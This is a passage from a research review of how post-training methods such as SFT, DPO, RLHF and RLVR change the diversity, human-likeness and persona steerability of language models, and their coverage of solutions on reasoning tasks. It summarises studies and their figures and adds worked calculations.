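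Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that tuning directly added 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, but subtracted 1.7 points by reducing the entropy of the predictions.

This comparison has two problems. First, Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages, a task post-trained models tend to be good at. The losses on divided questions might have been larger if the tuned models had answered as individuals. Second, any model that spreads its probability fairly evenly will do well when people are divided and badly when they agree, whether or not it has learned anything about them. The best base model scored only 16, so its advantage on divided questions may come partly from this effect.

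### Conversations and experiments

Conversation allows more variety than a survey, which restricts people to a few options. Kang and colleagues used seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to write a human participant's next message in real conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI and travel planning. One of their measures, MAUVE, groups human and generated messages into clusters using embeddings and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable by this test. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the instruction-tuned models substantially lower.

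The researchers also compared how well each model predicted human messages and its own. A model that has learned the human distribution should predict both about equally well, and base models nearly did. Instruction-tuned models predicted their own messages very well and human messages much less well.

The tuned models also behaved differently from people. In one travel-planning conversation, whoever played the traveller had a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was. The human and the base model both answered that they were fine, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. In the Qwen2.5 family, though, tuning brought the order of requests, answers and other conversational moves slightly closer to the human pattern.

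Kang and colleagues suggest a "tandem" method, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and the tuned model picks one without editing it. The resulting messages were nearly as varied as the base model's, and the order of conversational moves was closer to that of human conversations than with either model alone.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran a much larger test on psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. They measured the probability each model gave to people's responses. In almost every comparison, the base model gave them higher probability than its post-trained version did. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown over time, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in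 Qwen3.5.

This study also provides evidence against the sharpening hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, post-training doesn't change a model's most likely response, so the model should guess people's responses correctly as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models guessed correctly less often. They also found that giving a model a persona, by adding a person's age, nationality, education and similar facts to the prompt, made almost no difference to how well any model predicted that person, including base models.

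*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares five pairs of models on colour-choice and similarity tests. Only one pair includes a base model, although the tests are sometimes cited as evidence about base models. That pair compares the Llama 2 base model with its chat version, so it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The other four compare instruction-tuned models with versions trained on AI-generated preferences. The paper reports that preference training didn't raise diversity in the colour test, except in the Gemma pair at higher temperatures.

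### The shape of a simulated population

Xiao and colleagues test whether a simulated population is realistic as a whole, not only question by question. They treat each person's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire as a point in 44-dimensional space, then use three measures to compare the points for 1,144 simulated personas with those for 2,058 real Americans.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated persona nearby. The cutoff for "nearby" depends on how close each person's nearest human neighbours are. Uniformity compares the gaps between personas with the distances from random points to the nearest persona. A value of 0.5 means the personas are randomly scattered, and values near 1 mean they are tightly clustered. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the points vary in locally. The real people scored 0.57 on uniformity and 14.4 on complexity.

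None of the eight models matched the humans on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, 0.80, but a complexity of only 7.3, so its personas were spread widely but differed in fewer ways than people do. MiniMax-M2-Her had the highest complexity, 22.3, and no sign of clustering, but its coverage was 0.06, so its personas varied a great deal without resembling real people. Generating more personas hardly helped any of the models.

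The simulated personas came from many countries and had attributes that the researchers chose, so even a perfect simulation of them might not cover every American respondent. A more important limitation is that Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, because base models can't reliably follow an instruction to adopt a persona. Their results therefore show that post-trained models simulate populations poorly, but not that post-training is the cause. They do show that fine-tuning for role play can make the problem worse, since coverage fell from 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 in a version fine-tuned on characters from literature.

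### Advice with one bedside manner

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) study a case where the model isn't asked to imitate anyone. They took 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit and sorted the replies into five types they call personas. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, both constructively. An Enabler comforts without helping, a Doomer is harsh without offering a way forward, and a Technician gives neutral practical advice.

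The Healer persona accounted for 46% of the human replies and 91% to nearly 100% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of personas, which would be 5 if all types were equally common, was 3.9 for people and 1.0 to 1.5 for these models. In Olmo 3 7B, the largest change again came with supervised fine-tuning, when the Healer share rose from 27% to 70%. It then rose to 78% after DPO and fell to 74% in the final version.

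These figures depend on a language model's judgement of each reply. The Healer share rose in Olmo with each of three judges, but diversity fell with only one. The types are also closer to ways of handling a situation than to lasting traits, so a single persona could use several.

Human variety isn't always worth copying. When Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo model to imitate the human replies, its range of types returned to the human level, but much of the new variety was cynical or enabling. People with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original in only about a quarter of cases. A model that gives bad advice as often as people do would suit a survey researcher but not someone asking for help.

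### Base and chat models need different prompts

A sceptic can object that most of these comparisons change the prompt as well as the training. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for example, gave base models an unfinished interview transcript and told post-trained models to simulate a survey participant. Giving both kinds of model the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because it puts one of them at a disadvantage.

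The best available way to separate the effect of post-training from that of prompt format is to test both kinds of model in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) does this with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, checking which model in each pair better predicted about 10,000 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better 9.7 times as often as the post-trained one. The ratio was 5.0 when both received plain text and 5.3 when both received the chat template. Format therefore accounts for some of the base models' advantage, but they kept a clear lead even with the chat template, which they had never been trained on.

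Post-trained models did better, however, on single-round games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues think that people follow normative theory more closely in these situations, and that preference training favours such answers. Their test measures how well a model predicts choices, which is related to the variety of its answers but not the same thing.

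The SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of the Tulu models all received the same chat prompt, so a difference in format can't explain why DPO and RLVR changed the spread so little. Format may have contributed to the large drop from 1.22 to 0.59, because the prompt changed from plain text to chat at the same point.

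## Taking on another persona when asked

A model that expresses a narrow range of views by default may still take another when asked, and steerability is how reliably it does so. In some experiments, researchers tell the model which view to take. In others, they show it examples of one person's answers, and it has to infer that person's other answers. Post-training seems to make models more steerable with instructions but less steerable with examples.

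### Instructions and examples

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models built on Llama 2 to write statements as a person with a given background and opinion, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion. On average, 81% of statements did so for models with only supervised fine-tuning, 88% for models with DPO, and 90% for Meta's own chat models, trained with RLHF. Meta used different training data, so its figure is less comparable. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better instruction following.

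The preference-trained models took the requested side more reliably, but their statements had up to 58% less variety in meaning. All the models had more trouble when a political opinion was unusual for the assigned group. When the opinion was typical of the group, 92.5% of statements supported it, compared with 75.9% when it was not. Such unusual combinations are common in real people. In survey data that Liu and colleagues analysed, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

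Liu and colleagues also asked each model the original survey questions without a persona. Models were easier to steer towards their default opinion only 51.5% of the time, so a model's default view barely predicts which views it can express on request.

The results are worse when a model has to infer the persona. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. In most of its tasks, the model sees several outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and has to predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Some losses were small, such as Gemma's drop from 42.1% to 40.4% on World Values Survey answers.

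On ordinary tests of ability, where the examples only show what the task is, instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could therefore still learn from examples, but they adapted less well to a particular person. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give a model strong priors that a few examples can't override.

They also found a way to avoid most of the loss. They trained the base models with supervised fine-tuning on data from more than 40 sources, putting several outputs from the same source in each training example. In 15 comparisons on new data, these models matched the base model's accuracy in 10, beat it in 3 and did worse in 2. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce steerability if the examples require the model to adapt.

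### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues isolated one possible cause of lost steerability by training models towards one side of a disagreement and nothing else.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term orientation and indulgence. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, using only multiple-choice questions. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

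In the default test, the model is given a question and its two answers. In the steering test, the prompt also includes a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and an instruction that it overrides every other consideration. In the recognition test, the model is given the same principle but asked only which answer fits it better. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model answers correctly for both ends of the dimension, so random guessing would score about 25%.

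The researchers also removed the answer options and asked the model for a few sentences in its own words. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 is neutral. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs. The last row shows results for a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

| Stage | Trained side chosen by default | Steerability | Recognition | Steering in free text |
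|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 6.28 |
| After SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 5.85 |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% | 6.63 |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions. Most of the loss came early: steerability was down to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers.

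The loss was much smaller in free text. When the researchers asked for the side that training had opposed, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. A test that used only multiple-choice questions would have greatly exaggerated the loss.

DPO, which the researchers tried on GPT-4.1 mini, shows that a strong default and a loss of steerability can come apart. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β they tested. But steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2, where the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong, and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues quote the inverse of β, so the values here are converted.)

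RLHF on Llama 3.1 had a less consistent effect. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers on the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and about 90% at β = 0.02, and steerability fell faster when β was smaller. In free text, steerability depended on how long training lasted, and the models with weaker optimisation (larger β) ended up slightly less steerable, with a steerability rating of 4.31 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001.

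Some of these RLHF models may simply have been damaged. At β = 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-text answers as malformed. The training objective only compared the two options with each other, so it didn't stop probability from moving to other text. The evidence that stronger optimisation reduces steerability is therefore better for SFT and DPO than for RLHF, but that evidence comes from a single run per setting.

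Dierking and colleagues also tested what happens when raters disagree, by training reward models on preferences that favoured one side in 75% or 55% of the training questions. At the smallest β, the 75:25 preferences moved the default to the trained side in 93% of cases, about the same as unanimous preferences, and the 55:45 preferences moved it in 70%. This fits the earlier calculation that RLHF turns modest majorities into near-unanimity, although here much of the amplification happened in the reward model, which had learned from the 75:25 data to score the majority side higher on nearly every question.

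These experiments deliberately used a one-sided training signal. Ordinary post-training data covers many topics and includes some requests to take other views, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a finished assistant, so the experiments don't measure the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. They show what happens to steerability when training consistently rewards one view. This is a reason to check ordinary models for lost steerability, but it doesn't tell us how much they have lost.

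### Unable or unwilling

A model can fail to take a requested view because it can't tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but won't give that answer. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer. They conclude that this inability accounts for most of the loss and refusal for only a small part.

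Llama's low recognition score after SFT may come mostly from a habit of choosing the trained side, rather than from ignorance of what the principles mean. It scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always picks the trained side would score 0%, because it gets one end of each dimension right and the other wrong. The free-text answers also support this explanation, since a model that can still argue for a view must know roughly what that view is.

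To test the link between recognition and steering, the researchers trained the final SFT models on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while 90% of default answers stayed on the trained side. A model can therefore regain nearly all its steerability while keeping a strong default.

The repair doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the problem. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. Half the correct answers in the recognition training were also on the side that the model had learned to avoid, so the training may just have broken that habit. The repair had side effects too. In one run, the default moved back to the other side on most questions, and in another, only 21% of free-text answers were valid.

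A smaller experiment with survey questions doesn't fit the "can't" explanation well. The researchers chose 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before training, the Llama model could answer as either group on 46% of the test questions, but it recognised which answer belonged to which group on only 13%. After one-sided SFT, steerability fell to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. If steerability depended on recognition, the two should have moved together, as they did on CDEval.

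### Setting the mix of perspectives

Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default alone. For developers who want a more varied default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q, and adds a penalty to the RLHF objective for departing from it. If λ is the weight of this penalty and p_RLHF(s) is the share that perspective s would have under ordinary RLHF, the optimal share is

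p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = λ / (β + λ)

The result lies between the RLHF mix and the target, and it moves towards the target as λ grows. In the earlier example, two equally likely personas differed by 0.1 in reward, and RLHF with β = 0.02 changed the split to 99.3:0.7. With a 50:50 target and λ = 0.1, the split would be 70:30. Even if β were extremely small, the split would never go beyond 73:27, whereas ordinary RLHF would remove the weaker persona almost completely.

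The method needs a language model to judge the stance of each answer. It matches the target across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet a 50:50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and always taking the other side on the rest. Asking such a model the same question repeatedly would never produce both sides.

Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two small runs. In one, they rewarded competitive answers and set a target mix of attitudes to hierarchy. The probability of choosing the competitive side by default rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between the model's mix and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The other run had a similar but weaker result, with the divergence falling from 1.12 to 0.67. They leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

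### Role play after training on checkable answers

RLVR doesn't reward any particular character, but it could still affect role play if some characters are bad at mathematics. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models personas such as a physics professor, a carpenter and a kindergartener, then asking them to solve mathematics problems.

Oh and colleagues define the Persona Stability Score as accuracy under the worst persona divided by accuracy under the best. A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 32B scored 0.97 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71. They connect this gap to RLVR, which was part of the training for Qwen3 32B but not for the Llama models.

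This comparison between model families is confounded because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and overall ability. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93 without RLVR, so size or ability alone can account for much of the gap. Qwen3 4B scored as high as the 32B model, although it had learned by imitating larger Qwen3 models and had no RLVR itself. The same problem affects a role-play comparison, in which a judge model found that Llama 3.1 8B was more like a kindergartener than Qwen3 32B was in 50% of pairs, and less like one in 33%.

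Oh and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They started every version from the same model and trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They call the starting model "base", but it is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the results show how further training affects an assistant's role play, not how a pretrained model compares with an assistant. Their own method, persona-mixed RLVR, is ordinary RLVR with a randomly chosen persona added to each training prompt. None of the 25 training personas appears among the 16 test personas.

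Oh and colleagues measured role play with PersonaGym, a benchmark with five tasks, each scored from 1 to 5 by judge models. They focus on the persona consistency task, which tests whether a model keeps to its assigned identity when asked about it directly. The original study, *PersonaGym* (Samuel et al., 2025), tested ten models on 200 personas and 10,000 questions, and found that GPT-4.1 scored no higher than the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

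| Training | Average accuracy on MATH500 | Stability score | Persona consistency | Average of five role-play tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5% | 0.62 | 3.19 | 2.76 |
| SFT | 34.6% | 0.81 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 0.68 | 3.06 | 2.79 |
| Persona-mixed RLVR | 47.1% | 0.82 | 3.41 | 2.87 |

SFT harmed role play much more than RLVR did. Under RLVR, consistency fell from 3.19 to 3.06, which is too small a drop to mean much with 16 personas and no margin of error, and the average over all five tasks rose slightly. But that average also depends on toxicity. One task gives toxic replies a lower score, as *MOA* (2025) explains, so a model that faithfully played an abusive character would lose points. RLVR raised the score on that task from 2.91 to 3.25 but lowered the score for speaking like the character from 2.44 to 2.13. These results are some evidence that RLVR made the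 models slightly less expressive.

The SFT result depends on the training examples. Oh and colleagues used ordinary worked solutions, written without a persona. When they put personas in the prompts and had another model rewrite the solutions to match, consistency reached 3.31, slightly above the starting model's score. Fine-tuning can improve role play if the training data includes role play. *PersonaArena* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Qwen3 8B after SFT and DPO on role-play conversations, although scores from the same benchmark were also used to choose those conversations.

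In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward designed for role play significantly improved the diversity of the models' replies and left their consistency roughly unchanged. What the reward measures therefore seems to matter more than whether the training uses reinforcement learning.

PersonaGym tests only some of what makes role play realistic. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a model can keep a persona's voice without predicting what such a person would decide. A model could therefore score high on PersonaGym and still produce the stereotyped simulations found in surveys.

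### Why correctness can filter styles

Oh and colleagues explain their results by treating each answer as a combination of a style, such as a tone and vocabulary, and a chain of reasoning. They assume that a persona affects only the style. If a style leads to a correct answer with probability μ, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies its weight, before rescaling, by

e^(1/β) μ + (1 − μ) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ

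Suppose e^(1/β) = 10 and three styles start out equally likely, with success rates of 60%, 30% and 0%. Their weights grow by factors of 6.4, 3.7 and 1, so their shares become 58%, 33% and 9%. As β approaches zero, the shares approach 67%, 33% and 0%, so the filter removes the style that never succeeds but leaves a large share for the one that succeeds half as often as the best.

The assumption that a persona affects only style is doubtful for some characters. A kindergartener differs from a professor in knowledge as well as tone, so a realistic kindergartener *should* fail at competition mathematics. In one example, Oh and colleagues asked for the distance between two points on a grid. The starting model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, which is in character but doesn't answer the question. The SFT model solved the problem correctly but dropped the character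 entirely. The RLVR model began with the same excuse, then used Pythagoras' theorem and stopped before simplifying the result. The persona-mixed model gave the correct answer and said that a friend had explained the hard parts.

### What the stability score hides

The same optimum gives a formula for accuracy when training prompts include the persona. If the starting model is right with probability μ under some persona, the trained model is right with probability

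e^(1/β) μ / [e^(1/β) μ + 1 − μ]

This result holds without the assumption about style. With e^(1/β) = 10, accuracies of 0.30 and 0.60 under two personas become 3/3.7 = 0.81 and 6/6.4 = 0.94. The stability score rises from 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 to 0.81/0.94 = 0.86, because the weaker persona has more room to improve.

The formula does not measure whether replies are in character. Suppose that, under the weaker persona, half the correct replies and 90% of the wrong ones are in character. Before training, 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.9 = 78% of all replies are in character. Training to the optimum changes how often the model is right but not the mix of styles among correct replies or among wrong ones, so the share of replies in character falls to 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.9 = 58%. If correct and wrong replies had been equally in character, this share would not have changed, but the stability score would still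 be 0.86.

The score can also rise because a model gets worse. SFT raised the score on MATH500 from 0.62 to 0.81 mainly because accuracy under the best persona dropped from 46.0% to 37.2%. If accuracy under any one persona is zero, the score is zero regardless of accuracy under the others. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the score uninformative on very hard problems.

The formula also doesn't explain why persona-mixed RLVR improved role play. The reward doesn't depend on character, so at the optimum it can't make correct replies more in character than they were at the start. Oh and colleagues say that role-play tasks fall outside their theory. The rise in consistency from 3.19 to 3.41 may be a side effect of practising with personas, or noise.

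### A strong default or a lost ability

A model that still fails when clearly asked to take on a persona has lost the ability, rather than just having a strong default. By that test, GPT-4.1 mini had lost little after DPO at β = 2. After SFT, Llama could no longer choose an opposing answer from two options but could still argue for one, so evidence that a model can't take on a persona should come from more than one format.

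Retraining gives further evidence of whether a model has kept an ability, but it needs a control. If a little training restores the ability, the network may have kept most of what it needs, or the training may have taught the ability again. In the political survey experiment, recognition training raised steerability to 66%, well above the 46% the model had before any one-sided training, so at least some of the improvement was new. Giving the same recognition training to the original model would show how much.

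The difference between a suppressed persona and an erased one matters to a developer who can retrain the model, because they may be able to recover a suppressed persona with little training. A user who can only write prompts has lost any persona that no reasonable prompt brings out, even if the network still contains it.

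## Variety in the reasoning of models trained on checkable answers

Mathematics and code are well suited to studying whether training removes an ability or only stops a model from using it, because a program can check any number of answers. RLVR usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. If the model has also lost some ways of solving problems, the loss should appear when it gets hundreds of attempts at a problem.

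### More reliable, with less coverage

The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has one easy problem and one hard one:

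| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 40% | 2% | 21% | 51% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

Training more than doubles pass@1, but the untrained version overtakes the trained one at five attempts. With 256 attempts, the untrained version solves both problems almost every time, while the trained version usually solves only the easy one. Researchers often call pass@k at a large k "coverage".

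Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this crossover in mathematics, code and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' coverage. The researchers took 25 GSM8K problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

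They concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. On AIME, an American competition exam, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did raise coverage above the base model's.

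A common explanation is entropy collapse, in which a model's next-token probabilities become more and more concentrated during training. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give an approximate formula for the change in entropy after one small update:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA)

Here η is the size of the update, p is the probability of a token, and A is how far its reward exceeds the average. Entropy falls when the tokens a model already favours also tend to earn higher rewards. If a token with probability 0.9 leads to right answers more often than its rival, each update raises that probability further. If the less likely token led to right answers more often, entropy would rise at first.

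Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The training algorithm also matters. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the versions that score better. After training on GSM8K, GRPO models had lower coverage than their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved pass@1 less but raised average coverage using the same kind of reward, so the reward alone doesn't force a loss of coverage.

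### How much coverage is lost

Some of the reported crossovers may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public RLVR models at the usual length limits for statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. Only one model passed, and only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used.

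The length limit can create or hide a crossover. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model reached the limit in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for its RLVR version, so the test underestimated the starting model's ability. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell about 2 percentage points behind their starting model at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. Some models therefore do lose coverage, but the loss is smaller and less general than the early plots suggested.

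Yang found that most hard problems became easier after training, and that the whole late loss came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems that the trained model never solved. It usually settled on one wrong answer for each of these. Two AIME problems show how unpredictable the effect of training is. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, but the trained model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

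Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. In a typical setup, the model attempts each problem eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours. In their run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

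After training, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but more problems changed from solved to unsolved. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This is evidence against the claim that RLVR can only narrow coverage. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because training may have made very rare solutions common enough to appear. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts still has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

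*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that a crossover must happen if training makes the model worse on a well-populated tail of very hard problems, and doesn't happen otherwise. So Yue and colleagues could be right about their models, and researchers who trained for longer could also be right that theirs stayed ahead.

Training on one problem can also reduce the variety of answers to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) used a setup in which a problem that the model always fails gives no training signal, because every answer earns the same reward. The trained models still produced fewer distinct final answers to unsolved problems than their starting models did with the same number of samples. Training on other problems must have caused this, since the model uses the same weights for every problem. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR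 Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that rare solutions are especially vulnerable, because small groups of samples usually miss them and other updates can make them even rarer before training rewards them.

### Paths a model no longer starts

A model can stop using a method because it no longer starts it, or because it starts but fails to finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these failures using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Both solutions begin with "4 ×", which Zhou and Li call an entrance.

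In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Between steps 50 and 275, accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model rarely wrote answers in a valid format. The base model found only 10% of the solutions, so by this measure training first widened the range and then narrowed it to roughly where it began.

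The probability of solving a puzzle by a particular route is the probability of starting on it times the probability of finishing once started. Most of the fall was in the probability of starting. When Zhou and Li wrote the opening of the final model's answer, with words such as "Let me try: 4 ×", the rate of valid solutions through the chosen entrance rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. They also found 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When started on these, the later model finished 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (48%).

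Researchers gave RLVR models the first calculation of a solution to ordinary mathematics problems, choosing calculations that the base model had started with but the trained model had not. The trained models went on to reach a valid solution 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

These results suggest that training suppresses methods rather than deleting them, because a model that had lost a method would still fail when given the first step. Suppose a base model starts on a method 10% of the time, its trained version does so 0.1% of the time, and both succeed in 85% of the attempts where they start on it. In 64 attempts, the base model has a 99.7% chance of using the method successfully at least once. The trained model has a 5% chance, so it would probably look as if it had lost the method.

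Giving a model the first calculation also gives it a hint, and on open-ended problems it might use the hint and then return to its usual method. The Countdown test is stricter because it counts only solutions that keep to the chosen first calculation. Most of the problems that Yang's models no longer solved stayed unsolved even with a correct opening of up to 4,096 tokens. Training seems to have suppressed most of the omitted routes rather than erased them, but on a few problems the models behave more as if the solution were gone.

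Suppressed methods can be hard to recover with a prompt. Asking the final Countdown model for a different method raised its coverage of solutions by only 1.4 percentage points. Blending some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage from 11% to 15% without reducing accuracy, so a developer who has kept earlier versions can restore some variety that a user can't recover by prompting. In related work, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the output distribution and leaves the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

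The rest of the training recipe affects how much a model narrows. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation on six mathematics benchmarks. It fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with RLVR directly after pretraining, but only from 1.19 to 1.14 between the SFT and RLVR versions of Olmo 3. The Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining kept most of their variety, but they also changed little. Supervised training can also widen the range. In Zhou and Li's experiments, training a model on eight solutions per Countdown puzzle instead of one raised its coverage from 47% to 77%.

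### From solution paths to voices

Variety in solution paths is weak evidence about personas. Starting a puzzle with "4 ×" rather than "9 −" doesn't make someone a different kind of person, and one mathematician may know five proofs of the same theorem. Most of this variety is probably variation within a persona. The mechanism might still apply to personas, in that a model may be able to continue in a voice it no longer starts by itself, and training on some prompts may narrow its voice on others. Results on arithmetic don't establish either effect. The role-play scores that Oh and colleagues reported after RLVR are more direct evidence, and they changed little on average.

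Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace might also contain personas. It often includes questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these traces simulate a conversation between different perspectives. They used 8,262 problems to compare two reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same base models: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

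A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the perspectives in each trace. It filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire as each perspective, described that perspective's expertise, and assigned every part of the text to one of the perspectives. The diversity score for each Big Five trait was the standard deviation of that trait's scores across the perspectives in a trace.

In one task, the models had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in R1's trace and only one in V3's. One of R1's perspectives proposed alternatives, and another objected when a proposal added a new idea. Across all the problems, the voices in the reasoning models differed more from one another in extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness, even after an adjustment for the number of voices. They differed less in conscientiousness, because nearly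 all of them were diligent.

To see how such voices arise, Kim and colleagues trained the Qwen-2.5-3B base model on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct format the other 10%, with nothing for dialogue. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the traces showed more questions and answers and more conflict between perspectives. Changes of perspective also became more common until about step 160, then declined as fewer were necessary. In the example traces, the judge identified one methodical problem-solver at step 40 and two distinct voices at step 120, which referred to themselves as "we".

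### Wider inside, narrower outside?

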